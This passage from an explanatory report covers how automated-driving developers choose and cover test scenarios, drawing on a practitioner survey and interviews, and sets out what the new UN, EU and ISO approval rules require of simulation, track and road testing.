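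| Public datasets | 54% |
| Traffic laws and regulations | 40% |
| Accident reports | 23% |

Two in five used rules as a source, though not necessarily with a program that generated scenarios from them. Two interviewees had built scenario databases from traffic law. Others said track scenarios often took between two weeks and a month to set up. Simulation avoids that delay, but 65% of respondents found the tools for writing simulated scenarios cumbersome. In an example from Lou and colleagues, a single vehicle cutting into a lane takes 258 lines to describe in OpenSCENARIO.

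One interviewee described a failure that scenario tests had missed, in which the system had trouble detecting lane markings at sunset on Californian highways. An input model with "low sun" as a value would have included this condition, but one with only day, dusk and night might not have. Among the survey respondents, 63% rated finding such unexpected cases as important or very important.

The survey has clear limits. The researchers sent 1,978 invitations, and more than half of the respondents worked at research institutes. The survey also predates language models that can draft a scenario from a sentence.

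For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. The companies now combine scenarios from standards, experts, recorded driving and generators, and producing more of them no longer seems to be the main obstacle. The interviewees knew of no established way to tell when coverage was sufficient or when generated scenarios were realistic enough. One warned that scenarios produced by optimisation or AI can diverge from real driving.

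In practice, teams decide when to stop testing based on a mix of requirements, coverage figures, accumulated mileage and experience. Time and money also influence the decision, and sometimes force teams to accept known limitations. Some critical failures appear only occasionally and teams can't reproduce them, which is a problem for any method that assumes a concrete scenario gives the same result twice. The study had nine interviewees, seven of whom the researchers reached through their own contacts, so it can identify such problems but can't measure how common they are.

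### What the approval rules ask for

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice dated 30 July still lists No. 185 as a draft (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It would then bind the countries that had neither objected nor opted to wait. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, and countries have to write it into their own law before it binds anyone.

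Both sets of rules require manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to UN News and *ADS* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor the cars after approval. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, a requirement that resembles Waymo's use of the NIEON model.

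The ADS regulations prescribe little about the choice of scenarios. They rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session records in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The draft guidance covers ordinary, critical and failure situations. UNECE's summaries include no required number of scenarios or coverage percentage, so the manufacturer has to argue that its selection is good enough, and the authority has to judge that argument.

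European Union approval rules are somewhat more specific because they include a minimum set of traffic scenarios. But in addition to the tests, they too require documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

A third document, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, covers the simulator. It is a publicly available specification, which the International Organization for Standardization can issue faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that the specification assesses how well a simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. A manufacturer can submit the result as evidence under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements. A simulator could meet the specification even if the test suite run on it included no construction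 closures.

On these descriptions, none of the three documents accepts a coverage figure as proof of safety. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives a good technical reason not to, pointing out that the probability of a crash remains unknown even after a suite reaches 100% coverage of some criterion. A manufacturer can still put such a figure in its safety case, along with the list of parameters and values behind it. An assessor could then ask how many of the situations that arose in real driving were missing from the list, as in Waymo's check on 419 road events.
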